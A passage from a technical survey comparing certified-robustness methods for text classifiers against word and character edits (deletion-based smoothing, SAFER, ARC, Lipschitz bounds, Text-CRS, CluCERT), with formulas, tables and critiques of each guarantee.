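| LUN | 98.20 / 4.94 | 97.88 / 5.65 | 96.19 / 9.64 | 95.09 / 10.69 |

When its minimum deletion rate matches CERT-ED's fixed rate, AdaptDel increases the mean radius by 14 to 32%. AdaptDel+ more than doubles the radius on SpamAssassin and LUN, but much of that gain seems to come from deleting more words. On SpamAssassin, AdaptDel with a minimum rate of 95% gets nearly the same radius as AdaptDel+ and slightly higher accuracy. The comparison includes CERT-ED only at 90%, where no radius can exceed 6, so it doesn't show how much a higher fixed rate alone would have improved the radius.

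On Yelp, no version reaches a mean radius of 2, and smoothing lowers accuracy by more than ten points from 69.25%. Distinguishing a four-star review from a five-star one probably takes more words than remain in the copies.

These deletion methods took 1.8 to 4.8 seconds to certify one text on an A100 graphics processor. Nearly all of that time was spent running RoBERTa on the copies.

### Moving words

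A vote over deletions certifies more reorderings than its Levenshtein radius indicates. Moving one word to any other place counts as two edits. But deleting that word from both texts makes them identical, so the bound from the longest common subsequence falls by $1-p$, the same as for one replacement. With a deletion rate of 90% and a unanimous vote, the certificate covers moving up to six words anywhere in the text, while a Levenshtein radius of 6 covers only three such moves. In ARC's specification language, by contrast, an adjacent swap never moves a word more than one place.

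These certificates still cannot cover free reordering. Reversing a text of 20 different words leaves a longest common subsequence of only one word with the original, so the bound would have to allow for 19 moved words.

Text-CRS, a smoothing method from 2024, treats reordering as an operation of its own. It describes every edit as a rearrangement of positions combined with a change to the word vectors:

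- A substitution changes a vector and leaves the order alone.
- A reordering changes the order and leaves the vectors alone.
- An insertion moves an empty place to the right position and gives it the new word's vector.
- A deletion empties a word's place and moves it out of the way.

The certificate limits how far the vectors may move, so whether it covers a new word depends on that word's embedding. Huang and colleagues left Text-CRS out of their experiments because it handles one type of operation at a time and covers only part of the texts at a given edit distance. They calculate that, as an edit-distance certificate, it has radius 0 for any text of more than two words. This criticism matters more to a user who wants to allow arbitrary edits than to one who only wants to allow reordering, since a certificate for that one operation can still be useful.

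### A deterministic certificate for convolutional networks

Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid sampling by bounding how much one edit can change the scores. Let $g(x)$ be the correct label's lead over some other label. Suppose a constant $G$, called a Lipschitz constant, satisfies

$$|g(x) - g(z)| \le G\, d(x,z)$$

for all texts $x$ and $z$. Then $r$ edits reduce the lead by at most $Gr$, and the label is safe as long as $Gr < g(x)$. Once $G$ is known, a single run of the network gives the certificate.

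The difficulty is finding $G$, since the layers inside the network produce sequences of vectors, for which the Levenshtein distance has no meaning. The method measures them with the ERP distance, which works in a similar way. Inserting or deleting a vector costs the length of that vector, and replacing one vector with another costs the distance between them. Each layer can enlarge this distance by at most a certain factor, and multiplying the factors gives

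$$G = \lVert w_y - w_{\hat y}\rVert \cdot M(K_1)\cdots M(K_l)\cdot M(E).$$

Here $w_y$ and $w_{\hat y}$ are the last layer's weights for the two labels. $M(E)$ is the greatest length of any embedding or the greatest distance between two embeddings, whichever is larger. The $i$-th convolutional layer has one weight matrix for each position in its window, and $M(K_i)$ is the sum of the sizes of these matrices.

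Suppose a network only adds up embeddings, each a single number between −1 and 1. An insertion or deletion changes the sum by at most 1 and a replacement by at most 2, so $G = 2$, and a lead of 5 gives a radius of 2. Shifting the later symbols doesn't change the sum. Convolutional networks keep this property if they add up the results at the end, because they apply the same weights at every position. The proof covers only networks of this type.

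Training keeps the Lipschitz constant at 1, so a larger lead directly increases the radius. On AG News, certified accuracy was 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two. The method ran four to seven orders of magnitude faster than the alternatives and was the only one in the comparison that could certify more than one edit. Still, AG News has four equally common topics, so a classifier that always predicted the same topic would have a certified accuracy of 25% at any distance.

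These edits are also small, because the distance counts characters. Removing "the" and the space after it takes four edits, and turning "movie" into "film" takes five. A radius of 2 covers typos but hardly any of the word-level edits in ARC's experiments.

CERT-ED's median radius on AG News is two words. A one-character edit changes at most two words, as when a new space splits a word, so that radius covers any one-character edit to the median article. CERT-ED therefore certifies more, but it uses a much larger network and gives a statistical guarantee.

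### SAFER and ARC on the same network

Synonym swaps allow the cleanest comparison between a vote and a deterministic certificate. SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) votes over copies of the input in which random synonyms replace the words. Zhang and colleagues applied SAFER and ARC to the same two Bi-LSTMs on IMDB, using SAFER's synonym lists. These lists differ from those in the other IMDB experiments, so the results differ too. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

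| Swaps allowed | Certificate | Network trained with random augmentation | Network trained with ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ARC | 0.2 | 82.0 |
| 1 | SAFER | 90.0 | 87.2 |
| 2 | ARC | 0.1 | 79.6 |
| 2 | SAFER | 89.7 | 86.7 |

For two swaps on the ARC-trained network, SAFER certifies 86.7% and ARC 79.6%. SAFER does even better on the network trained with random augmentation, for which ARC can prove almost nothing. SAFER certifies by vote, so the network doesn't need special training to keep interval bounds tight and can keep more of its accuracy.

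Statistical error can't explain SAFER's 7.1-point lead. Zhang and colleagues set the chance of a false certificate to 1% per review, so false certificates add at most one point to certified accuracy on average.

However, ARC certifies the network itself, which needs one run per prediction, while SAFER certifies the vote. A user who wants SAFER's guarantee therefore has to make every prediction by vote, not with the base network alone. SAFER also needs thousands of random copies of each review and covers only substitutions.

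| Method | Texts covered | Guarantee | Classifier covered | Work per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | listed edits, each with a budget | deterministic | LSTMs, Tree-LSTMs, one-layer transformers | one recursion over the text |
| SAFER | synonym swaps | statistical | a vote over any classifier | thousands of runs |
| CERT-ED, AdaptDel | all texts within a word distance | statistical | a vote over any classifier | 5,000 runs in the experiments |
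| Lipschitz bound | all texts within a character distance | deterministic | convolutional networks | one run |

### Newer methods for substitutions

Several recent methods stay with substitutions, and their guarantees need a careful reading. The growth bound matrix of Bouri and Saoud, which limits a network's reaction to each input number, also works for S4, a newer type of recurrent model. *S-GBT* adds a limit on the second derivatives. With $M_{ij}$ and $T_{ijk}$ for the limits on the first and second derivatives and $d_j$ for the change to input $j$, its bound on the change in output $i$ is

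$$\sum_j M_{ij}|d_j| + \frac12\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|d_j||d_k|.$$

But the first sum is already a valid bound, because $M_{ij}$ limits the derivative over the whole input region, and adding the second sum can only make the bound larger. Penalising second derivatives may still help in training, but for a given network this formula can't prove more than the earlier one.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, apply smoothing to large language models. A language model first shortens the input to its most important words. The method then replaces random words with synonyms, groups the resulting texts by meaning, keeps only the largest group and takes a vote. For a shortened text of $n$ words, of which $s$ stay unchanged in each copy, changing $d$ words can shift a vote share by at most

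$$\gamma\left(1 - \binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how reliably the synonyms preserve the meaning.

The certification procedure takes $\gamma$ as an input. With ten words, three of them unchanged, and $d = 1$, the bracket equals 0.3. The winning class then needs a lead of more than 60 points if $\gamma = 1$, but only 30 if $\gamma = 0.5$. The certificate's soundness therefore depends on the chosen value of $\gamma$. The radius also counts changes to the shortened text. Changing one word of the original might lead the language model to keep different words, which the certificate doesn't cover.

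### Listed edits with a vote

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues suggested extending SAFER to the sets of edits that ARC can handle. As of December 2026, no published method appears to have done this, although RS-Del's theorem already allows separate budgets for different types of edit. If a text $z$ results from $x$ through $a$ deletions and $b$ replacements, the theorem gives

$$p_y(z) \ge \frac{p_y(x) - 1 + p^{\,a+b}}{p^{\,a}}.$$

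With a deletion rate of 90%, the label needs 74.9% of the votes to be certified against up to two deletions and two synonym swaps. A certificate of radius 4, which covers the same texts and many others, needs 84.4%.

The gain is much larger for deletions alone. With a vote share of 99%, the radius for arbitrary edits is 6, but the formula allows 37 deletions. About 2% of the copies of $x$ lack all 37 of those words, and these copies have the same distribution as copies of the shortened text. If more than half of these copies got the wrong label, $x$ could not have 99% of the votes.

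The formula still treats a synonym like any other word, so it doesn't benefit from short replacement lists. SAFER uses the lists but can't handle changes in length. A combined method could make copies by deleting some words and replacing others with random synonyms, but it would need a new proof.
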